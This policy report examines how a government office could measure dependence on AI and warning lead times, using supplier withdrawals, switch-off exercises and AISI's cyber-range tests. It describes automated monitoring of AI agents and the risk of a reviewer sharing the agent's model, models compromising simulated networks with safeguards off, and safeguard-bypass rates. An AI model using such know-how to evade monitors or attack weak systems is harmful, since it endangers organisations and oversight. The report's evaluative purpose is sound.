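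A monitoring office needs to count both lines of code and software releases. Here, it would have seen a dramatic increase in code but only a moderate improvement in releases, and that gap shows where work is still waiting on people. The gap could close quickly if AI takes over the checking. Anthropic has already automated much of its security monitoring. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time, and that automated systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and does not replace the review of finished work, but the same approach could spread to reviewing code or housing claims. If it does, the office should measure how many errors the AI reviewer misses, especially if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

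### Signals, delegation and consequences

An office can use each signal in the table below to identify which kind of delegation to look for next and where the first damage would probably appear. No single score is enough to justify a purchase or a new law.

| Signal | Delegation it makes plausible | Harm or dependence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers make fewer errors with the agent's drafts than alone, on the same files | The agent drafts housing decisions and a caseworker approves them | Approvals that take seconds, and known errors that caseworkers miss in practice batches |
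| Checking gets much cheaper while the error rate stays the same | Approval replaces full human decisions, even where errors are expensive | Fewer staff who can still decide a claim by hand |
| Severe errors are very rare in a large test, and appeals are fast | The agent grants simple claims, with later review | Wrong decisions concentrated in one group, such as students |
| Reliable tools exist for every step, from opening a claim to paying the rent | The agent completes whole claims without a person at the keyboard | Wrong payments that the council cannot recover, and no manual process during an outage |
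| AI callers pass as human, and the cost per call falls below the expected gain | Fraudsters run telephone scams without human callers | Many small losses, and near-identical calls reported to banks and police |
| Agents succeed at least occasionally on hacking tasks, at a falling cost per success | Criminals attack large numbers of poorly protected systems at once | Break-ins at small organisations such as schools and clinics |
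| AI reviewers catch as many planted errors as human reviewers | Companies let agents write, review and release software | Faults that pass through both the agent and its reviewer, and staff who no longer understand the code |
| AI leads a rapidly growing share of an AI company's research | The company gives agents whole research projects | New models arriving faster than outside testers can evaluate them |

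## How can a government tell that it has come to depend on AI?

People depend on AI only if they lack an adequate substitute, so heavy use alone doesn't show dependence. In the week before the UK's 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users looked up election topics with AI, which AISI estimates was 13% of eligible voters. But web search informs people about as well as chatbots do, so most of those voters could have used a search engine if the chatbots had gone offline.

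Use can also rise for reasons that have little to do with need. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American defence official who refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Usage records would show those staff using AI for everything, even if they could manage well without it.

Whether a service depends on an AI system can be worked out from three lengths of time. Let R be the time needed to restore an acceptable service without the system, N the notice the supplier gives, and D the time the service can run badly before people come to serious harm. The service depends on the system if

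R > N + D

Suppose a council would need 12 weeks to hire and train enough caseworkers to decide housing claims by hand, and tenants can wait two weeks. If the supplier gives 11 weeks' notice, the council has 13 weeks and can cope. If the system fails overnight, the council is ten weeks short. A monitoring office should therefore do this calculation for both a planned withdrawal and a sudden loss.

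### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense had to find out how long it would take to replace Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and it was built into Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

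Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

The change was faster than that, though it missed the deadline. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. In early October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

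The department may not have needed the full seven months, because some staff delayed the work in the hope that the dispute would end. The figure also measures how long the department took to change suppliers, which is weak evidence of how it would cope without AI. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude remained in use until about a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. The department therefore never had to do its most urgent work without the system.

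It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his department's decision and the contractor was criticising it, so neither account is a good substitute for running the old and new models on the same tasks.

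A replacement can also fall short because of the software around it. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an office should test a substitute with the tools staff would have.

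The department also unintentionally created a rough test of dependence. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) describes a memo that allowed exemptions from the ban only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". Units requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for limiting the risks. A monitoring office could learn a lot from these requests about where the department depends on AI, although units have a reason to exaggerate if they prefer the banned tool.

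### Four figures for each service

An office should be able to collect this information without waiting for a political dispute. The table uses invented readings to show what it could record for a housing service.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work AI does | Logs of the claims system | AI drafts 90% of decisions, and 60% take effect before anyone reviews them |
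| Suppliers able to take over | Procurement records and a test on the council's own claims | Four approved, but only one connected to the income records and tested |
| Time to restore the service without AI | Switch-off exercise | 40% of normal output on the first day, 100% after 12 weeks |
| Staff who still practise the skill | Claims decided by hand | 12 of 40 caseworkers decided a claim unaided in the past three months, with 9% wrong compared with 6% two years earlier |

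A register of government AI use is the natural place to keep these figures. US agencies already keep such inventories, and reporters used them in February to find out which agencies would lose Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* found that the Department of Commerce used Claude to write analytical reports and that a national laboratory in Idaho was testing it for coding. Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic as one of several suppliers for summarising documents.

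An office can learn from these descriptions whom to call when a supplier disappears, but not how much of the work Claude did or what staff would do instead. An inventory of an agency's own systems can also miss AI inside the products it buys. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic, which suggests the Pentagon did not already know. A government contracts lawyer told Reuters that most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

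Procurement records can fill some of these gaps, but spending is a poor measure of dependence. The Department of Health and Human Services rolled out Claude to all its staff in December 2025 under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year, which would rank last among contracts by value. A contract's terms are more useful, especially which model the product runs on, how much notice the supplier must give, and whether the agency keeps its instructions and past cases if it leaves.

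### Counting suppliers properly

Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". Other companies sold capable models at the time, but a supplier can take over quickly only if it already has security approval, a connection to the right records and good results on the agency's own tasks. A department with five possible suppliers may have none that meets all three conditions.

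Two products can also run on the same model, so the office has to count the underlying models. The right count also depends on what might go wrong. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide. A second American supplier helps a British council if one company has an outage, but the two may count as one supplier when the risk is American export controls, which could cut off both.

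A central office can notice when departments are all relying on the same backup, which no single department can see from its own plan. Suppose 30 of a government's 40 main AI services run on one model, and every department names the same company as its backup. Each department's plan may be sound on its own, but the company may not have the capacity to take on 30 services in the same week. The office could ask the company how much extra work it can guarantee and then decide which services get priority.

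Models that a government can download and run itself offer some protection, because no supplier can switch them off remotely. AISI put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025, depending on the test. A fallback eight months behind would be good enough for many routine jobs. The government would still need computers to run it and staff who know how to connect it and keep it up to date.

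### Running a switch-off exercise

Somebody has to turn off the AI to find out how long it takes to restore a service. The council could start by having caseworkers decide a random tenth of its housing claims without the agent for a day. The office would record how long each claim took and how many decisions were wrong. If that goes well, the council could turn off the agent completely for a day and later for a week. A manager should be able to end the exercise if waiting times pass an agreed limit.

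Turning off the agent for only a tenth of claims protects tenants, but it won't show what happens when staff are overwhelmed. If A claims arrive each week, staff can decide M of them by hand and the outage lasts T weeks, the backlog is

B = (A − M) × T

If the restored service can decide C claims a week and A new claims arrive each week, clearing a backlog of B claims takes B / (C − A) weeks. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each week and staff can decide 400 without the agent. After a three-week outage, 1,800 tenants are waiting. If the restored service can handle 1,200 claims a week, it will need another nine weeks to catch up. Another council might use AI for the same share of its claims but have staff who can decide 900 a week by hand. Its backlog would be only 300, and it would clear it in a week and a half.

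The exercise also tests whether staff have lost the skill. The office should compare their speed and accuracy with results from before the council introduced the agent, and report separately on caseworkers who joined afterwards. Otherwise, good results from experienced staff may hide the fact that newer staff aren't learning the skill.

The American cases provide little evidence on whether staff lose skills by using AI. The health department announced that it would disable access to Claude less than three months after giving it to all staff, and the US government and military had used Anthropic's products only since 2024. The people who returned to Excel had learned to use it before they had an AI model, which may not be true of staff hired in 2030.

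### Interruptions as natural experiments

Companies and governments sometimes withdraw an AI system for reasons unrelated to how well its users are coping. These interruptions can show what happens without the system, if someone measures the effect.

The suspension of Fable 5 was the clearest opportunity so far to observe dependence on AI. Anthropic restored access on 1 July 2026, after a suspension that IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* puts at 19 days. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the US government dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. IBTimes UK collected users' jokes and complaints when the model came back, but these cannot show how much work had stopped and how much had moved to another model.

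To measure that, an office could have compared developers who used Fable 5 heavily with similar developers who used other models. Suppose the first group's weekly software releases fell from 100 to 80 during the suspension, while the second group's fell from 100 to 97. The loss of Fable 5 would account for about 17 of the 20 missing releases. If the gap had closed by the third week, that would suggest users had found substitutes. The comparison isn't perfect, since Fable 5 users switching to other services all at once could have slowed those services down too.

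An interruption may also continue after access returns. Fable 5 came back with temporary limits on usage and a new filter that sometimes blocked harmless coding tasks. BridgeMind, a group that runs benchmarks, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, partly because the system kept handing tasks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified that result. An office could check for such a drop by running its own test claims before and after an interruption.

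OpenAI's pause in September affected work inside the company, not service to customers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI's researchers had been giving agents a growing share of their tasks, so a record of which projects stopped, which slowed and which were unaffected would show how far the company's research depends on its own models.

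After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline, so Cursor's access was never interrupted, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December.

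Even so, the dispute gives a useful value for N. Cursor had 76 days to prepare, while the Pentagon took about 220 to replace Claude. A public body that had a contract like Cursor's and took as long as the Pentagon would go nearly five months without a working replacement. It could also lose its AI system because of a dispute between two companies it has no direct contract with.

Planned model retirements are a more regular source of evidence. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would stop working in its developer service on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that OpenAI will not redirect requests to a newer model, so any program still using a retired model will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day. Switching can also cost more. The recommended replacement for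 GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2.

Each time a supplier retires a model, a monitoring office could ask every department to report how long it took to move to a new one, what broke and what the new model costs. This would measure R without the office having to switch anything off. If a department discovers that it was still using GPT-5 only when it gets an error message, it probably needs a better register.

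### People who depend on AI for company

A government may also want to know whether its citizens depend on AI. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The daily group is about 80 respondents, enough to show that such people exist in significant numbers but too few to study in detail. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that a quarter of regular users turn to AI for meaningful conversation. This figure cannot be compared directly with AISI's 33%, which is a share of everyone surveyed.

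Here too, how often people use a chatbot doesn't show on its own whether they depend on it. Someone who talks to one every evening may have plenty of friends, and a monthly user may have nobody else to ask.

AISI therefore looked at how users reacted when a service failed. It studied a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million users devoted to CharacterAI, which offers conversations with AI characters. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, this rose more than 30-fold, and the posts became more negative. Many people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which AISI interpreted as symptoms of withdrawal. Others said they were sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked for support.

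These accounts are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common the problem is. A 30-fold rise means roughly 1,000 posts an hour, which is one in 2,500 of the forum's users even if a different person wrote each post. People who barely noticed the outage had no reason to post, and some who did post may only have wanted to know whether the service was down. The posts also do not show whether a person was already anxious before the outage or felt better the next day. Any popular game's forum might see some increase in posts when the game stopped working, so a game outage would be a helpful comparison.

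Researchers could run a better study by recruiting users in advance, asking about their mood and sleep every day, and waiting for an outage. They could also pay randomly chosen volunteers to stop using their chatbot for a week, with support available for anyone who became distressed. They should ask participants what they did instead, because someone who phones a friend has a substitute for the chatbot.

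Companies give individuals much less protection than they give businesses. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT all at once. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that business customers who used those models through OpenAI's developer service kept them. For someone attached to a particular model's manner, N was zero, and a more capable model was not necessarily a substitute.

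### Is dependence a reason to worry?

One view is that a government that uses AI widely will come to depend on it, as happens with useful technologies. Societies already depend on electricity, clean water and mobile phones, and few people would give these up to be less dependent. Nobody expects a housing office to keep enough clerks to work without computers.

Dependence on a technology is often worth accepting, but that isn't a strong reason to leave it unmeasured, because the safest of these technologies have backups that people test. A hospital depends on electricity, so it has generators and runs them regularly. Replacing an AI model can be harder, because a generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, while a new model may make different mistakes and need different instructions. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the Pentagon's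 long transition showed these systems are "not just plug and play".

In other respects, AI is easier to replace than a power grid. A city usually has only one grid, but several companies sell capable models, and a government can keep its own copy of an open model. The Pentagon changed suppliers within a year during a military conflict, although it kept the old system running for most of that time.

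How much to spend on a backup depends on how likely an interruption is. Suppose keeping enough caseworkers in practice costs a council £60,000 a year and would prevent a £2 million loss if the AI system failed for several weeks. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is above 3% a year. Nobody has a long enough record to estimate that chance well. But in the first half of 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using one leading supplier and, less than four months later, took that supplier's best public model offline. A council that relied on such a supplier would have trouble defending an estimate below 3%.

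## How much warning has monitoring given so far?

A council that wants to protect its services from AI-assisted attacks needs a warning before attackers can carry them out. A warning's lead time is the time between the warning and the point when what it warns about becomes widely possible. The fullest public evidence on lead times comes from hacking. AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has published enough estimates for outsiders to compare them with what happened next.

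### A trend that changed twice in six months

AISI's cyber time horizon works like METR's, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks, and the other task lengths are estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, which makes progress look slower.

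In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. METR's software results implied a similar 4.2 months, and leaving out any one model kept AISI's estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check showed that the estimate didn't depend on any single model, but not that future models would follow it. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

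By a rough calculation, both estimates were too slow. Growing from 16 minutes to two hours takes about 2.9 doublings. Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release in late September 2025, the frontier would have reached two hours in September 2027 at the first rate and in November 2026 at the second. But by July 2026, AISI already put the best models at roughly two hours with the same token limit. The first date was therefore at least 14 months too late and the second at least four, though Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend.

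The tasks were also too easy to show how far the new models had advanced. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI says its curve is a fit to past results, not a prediction. That caution is fair, but a ministry deciding when to replace an old computer system has to assume some rate of progress, and it will probably use the rate from AISI's curve.

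### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. Short exercises test one skill at a time, while a range also tests whether an agent can plan, remember what it has learned and keep going for hours.

*The Last Ones* has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody tries to stop it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

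In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the increase from three to six. But the newer version also finished a second range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An office that tests each model only once could miss an improvement like this.

In April, AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models or reveal trends. It planned to build harder ones.

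### Zero Energy

The hardest of these, *Zero Energy*, imitates the computer systems of a fictional company with commercially sensitive research. AISI worked on it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on security, helped review the design. Designing, building and securing the range took five months.

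The builders of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no planted route. The agents received one objective, to gain control of the research part of the network, and had to work out how to do it themselves.

AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

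| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

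Several features of the test made the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders. It was also small, lacked the security updates issued since September, and had one of its usual protections off for technical reasons.

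A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the network's outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require. They still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network, but poor evidence that they can break in from outside. The error should matter less for the comparison with Sol, which presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

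In other respects, the test may understate the danger. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. Help Net Security reports that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

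An outside evaluation in September had been more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the December result, because the two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Zero Energy had no security team, so it would not have exposed much of this weakness in evasion.

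### What the NCSC did with the result

The NCSC published its response on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

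He told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. They should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and practise isolating and restoring their systems. They should also take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. In April, AISI had also recommended regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. The test result mainly gave organisations a reason to act sooner. For example, a council with housing records on an old server might have planned to replace the server in three years. After December, it would have to justify leaving the server connected for three more months.

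OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 89 days before this warning. The delay was shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI tested that model before release, and the results appeared about two weeks after it went on sale. The prime minister received the results before the public did.

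The 89 days do not mean that every customer could do what Astra did in the range, because OpenAI sold the model with safeguards and required additional checks before giving anyone wider access to its cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got through, and the figure comes from the company selling the model.

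In late November, an AI-assisted attack disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions. On the day AISI published its results, millions of benefit claimants were already in their fifth day without many of those services. The attack shows why a three-month delay matters, although the government had not said who was responsible and no published evidence connects the attack to a model like Astra.

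### How long before others have the same capability?

A criminal who cannot get past OpenAI's safeguards could wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users, and they can often remove its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between the release of a closed model and that of a comparable open one as time for defenders to prepare.

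AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

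The lead time is then the lag minus the delay before the warning:

L = G − d

G is the time from a closed model's release to the release of a comparable open model, and d is the time from the closed model's release to the warning. For GPT-6 Astra, d was 89 days.

| Assumed lag | Comparable open model | Lead time from 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early January 2027 | 33 days |
| 7 months | Early April 2027 | 123 days |
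| 10 months, as in parts of 2025 | Early July 2027 | 214 days |

A council could disconnect an old server in 33 days, but probably could not buy and install a replacement. Haigh gave a less specific date, expecting open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's "during 2027". He cited AISI's figure of a four-to-six-month lag.

The estimate is fragile, partly because it comes from only two open models, and AISI compared both with closed models from before the jump in April. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The result also depends on the test. On short tasks, the second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

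A few companies can also change the lag by choosing whether to publish a strong model. Someone could shorten it by stealing a closed model or finding a reliable way around its safeguards.

Price matters too, because a cheap model would let criminals attack many more targets. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

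An office can check the estimate by testing each new open model on The Last Ones. If the lag of 4 to 7 months still applied after April, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

### How well have forecasters done?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In late 2025, it asked the panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

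This looks like an error of almost five years, but according to a comment on the article, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in all. The experts' 14% would have been about two problems. Still, earlier work by FRI found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, and Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon proved too low within two months.

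Forecasts can also be too high. In Naam's analysis, extrapolations of METR's chart were too high for OpenAI's own research work. An office that raised every forecast to correct for past underestimates might predict test scores better but workplace outcomes worse.

Forecasts of government action are harder to score. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because both models had already been released. A suspension like this could still disrupt a British council that lost its AI model overnight, so an office should word its questions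 around the disruption it is worried about.

The same survey included a forecast that an office can check soon. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The actual total will be only a rough guide to how fast AI is progressing, since many victims never report their losses.

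AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was wrong, but the published accounts do not say how confident it was. A forecast with a probability is more useful because someone can score it. One common method, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AISI had given a 5% chance that a 2026 model would solve the range, its score would be 0.90, while a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36. After a few dozen forecasts, a minister could see how much the office's confidence is worth.

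### Thresholds fixed in advance

Because forecasts are often wrong, an office can also agree beforehand what action a particular test result will trigger. OpenAI has such a threshold for its own models. It rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

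In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. This standard is cautious because it takes effect before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous, and it gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards before the rollout. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided on the response, and none of this required councils to update their servers.

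A government can work out its own threshold from the time it needs to respond. If a capability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of h, the response takes R months and the horizon doubles every D months, the trigger should be at

h × 2^(−R/D)

Suppose models become dangerous at a 20-hour horizon and replacing the government's most vulnerable systems takes a year. If the horizon doubles every eight months, work has to begin when it reaches about seven hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, work has to begin at 3.4 hours, and if it doubles every three months, at 1.25 hours. If the government began work at 3.4 hours and the horizon then doubled every three months, models would reach 20 hours in less than eight months, more than four months before the new systems were ready.

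The trigger also has to be within the range the test can measure. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes 12 hours, so officials could not reliably use the suite to tell whether models had passed 20 hours. The rule should specify the token budget, the scaffold and the number of successful runs, or officials will argue about whether a model has reached the trigger instead of responding.

Each trigger needs a named official and a deadline. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with advice, which organisations could ignore. The table gives an invented example of a stricter arrangement for public bodies.

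| Trigger | Who acts, and by when | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A model finishes an undefended range at least once | Heads of security in each public body, within a month | List every system that nobody can update or monitor |
| A model finishes a hardened range in half its runs | The same officials, within two weeks | Disconnect those systems or isolate them |
| An open-weight model does the same | The responsible minister, within two days | Approve emergency staff and money for any system still exposed |

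The first of these triggers would have taken effect in April 2026 and the second in December. A council that made its list in May would have had half a year to plan how to process housing claims without the old server.

The steps start small because a false alarm does more harm when the response is drastic. Making a list takes a few days of work and is useful even if no attack comes. Disconnecting the housing records may delay rent payments, and after two false alarms a council might refuse to do it again. Acting too late can do even more harm, as the outage at the Department for Work and Pensions suggests.

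An office also has to be careful about which alarms it counts as false. If every council disconnects its old servers and no attack succeeds, the warning may look unnecessary because it worked. To find out whether an intruder would have got in, the office could have testers attack an isolated copy of one of those servers.

### Forecasting, early detection or description

AISI has mostly described cyber capabilities soon after they appeared rather than predicting them. Both of its trend estimates understated the pace of progress, its prediction for Zero Energy was wrong, and GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months when the public learned what it could do in a hardened network. For organisations worried about criminals using open-weight models, the Astra result may still count as early warning, arriving about one to four months before those models can do the same if their recent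 lag holds.

The UK government's most successful forecast was also its vaguest. In April 2026, it told business leaders to prepare for AI capabilities "to rapidly increase over the next year". The forecast turned out to be right and came about seven months before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but it contained no dates or thresholds that a council could have used to decide which system to deal with first.

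The time needed to build the test probably explains much of the delay in December. To have Zero Energy ready by 3 September, AISI would have had to start building it in early April, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before AISI had reported any model finishing The Last Ones. If the range had been ready and AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, the warning could have come on the day of the rollout. That would have added 89 days to every lead time in the table of open-weight lags and raised the shortest from one month to four.

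## Who should do the monitoring, and what access do they need?

A monitoring office can give early warning only if it has a suitable test and access to the model. AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, but apparently had not yet finished the Zero Energy test. It did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

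### Five bodies with different jobs

| Body | Main job | Power over developers | Access to models | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests frontier models, mainly for security risks | None | Voluntary, often before release and sometimes with safeguards off | Test results, methods, software for testers, a trends report |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models and develops standards, with a focus on national security | None | Voluntary | Evaluations, some jointly with AISI |
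| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | The Commission, to which it belongs, can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Can be compulsory | Guidance for developers |
| OECD | Compares AI with human abilities and advises governments | None | No special access | Capability indicators, the job exposure measure |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Helps national bodies agree on testing methods | None | Through its members | Joint exercises, notes on good practice |

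AISI does the most publicly visible testing. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it tests leading systems before and after release and shares its findings with developers, national security partners and other countries. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, said AISI had tested over 30 models by April.

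AISI also has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and CAISI's at $10 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CAISI can make up for some of the difference by sharing work. In July, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

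The International Network is useful mainly because results are hard to compare if each country uses its own scaffold and scoring. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, the Network's members tested agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. AISI reported in July 2026 that the Network had met in Seoul that year to continue work on common practice.

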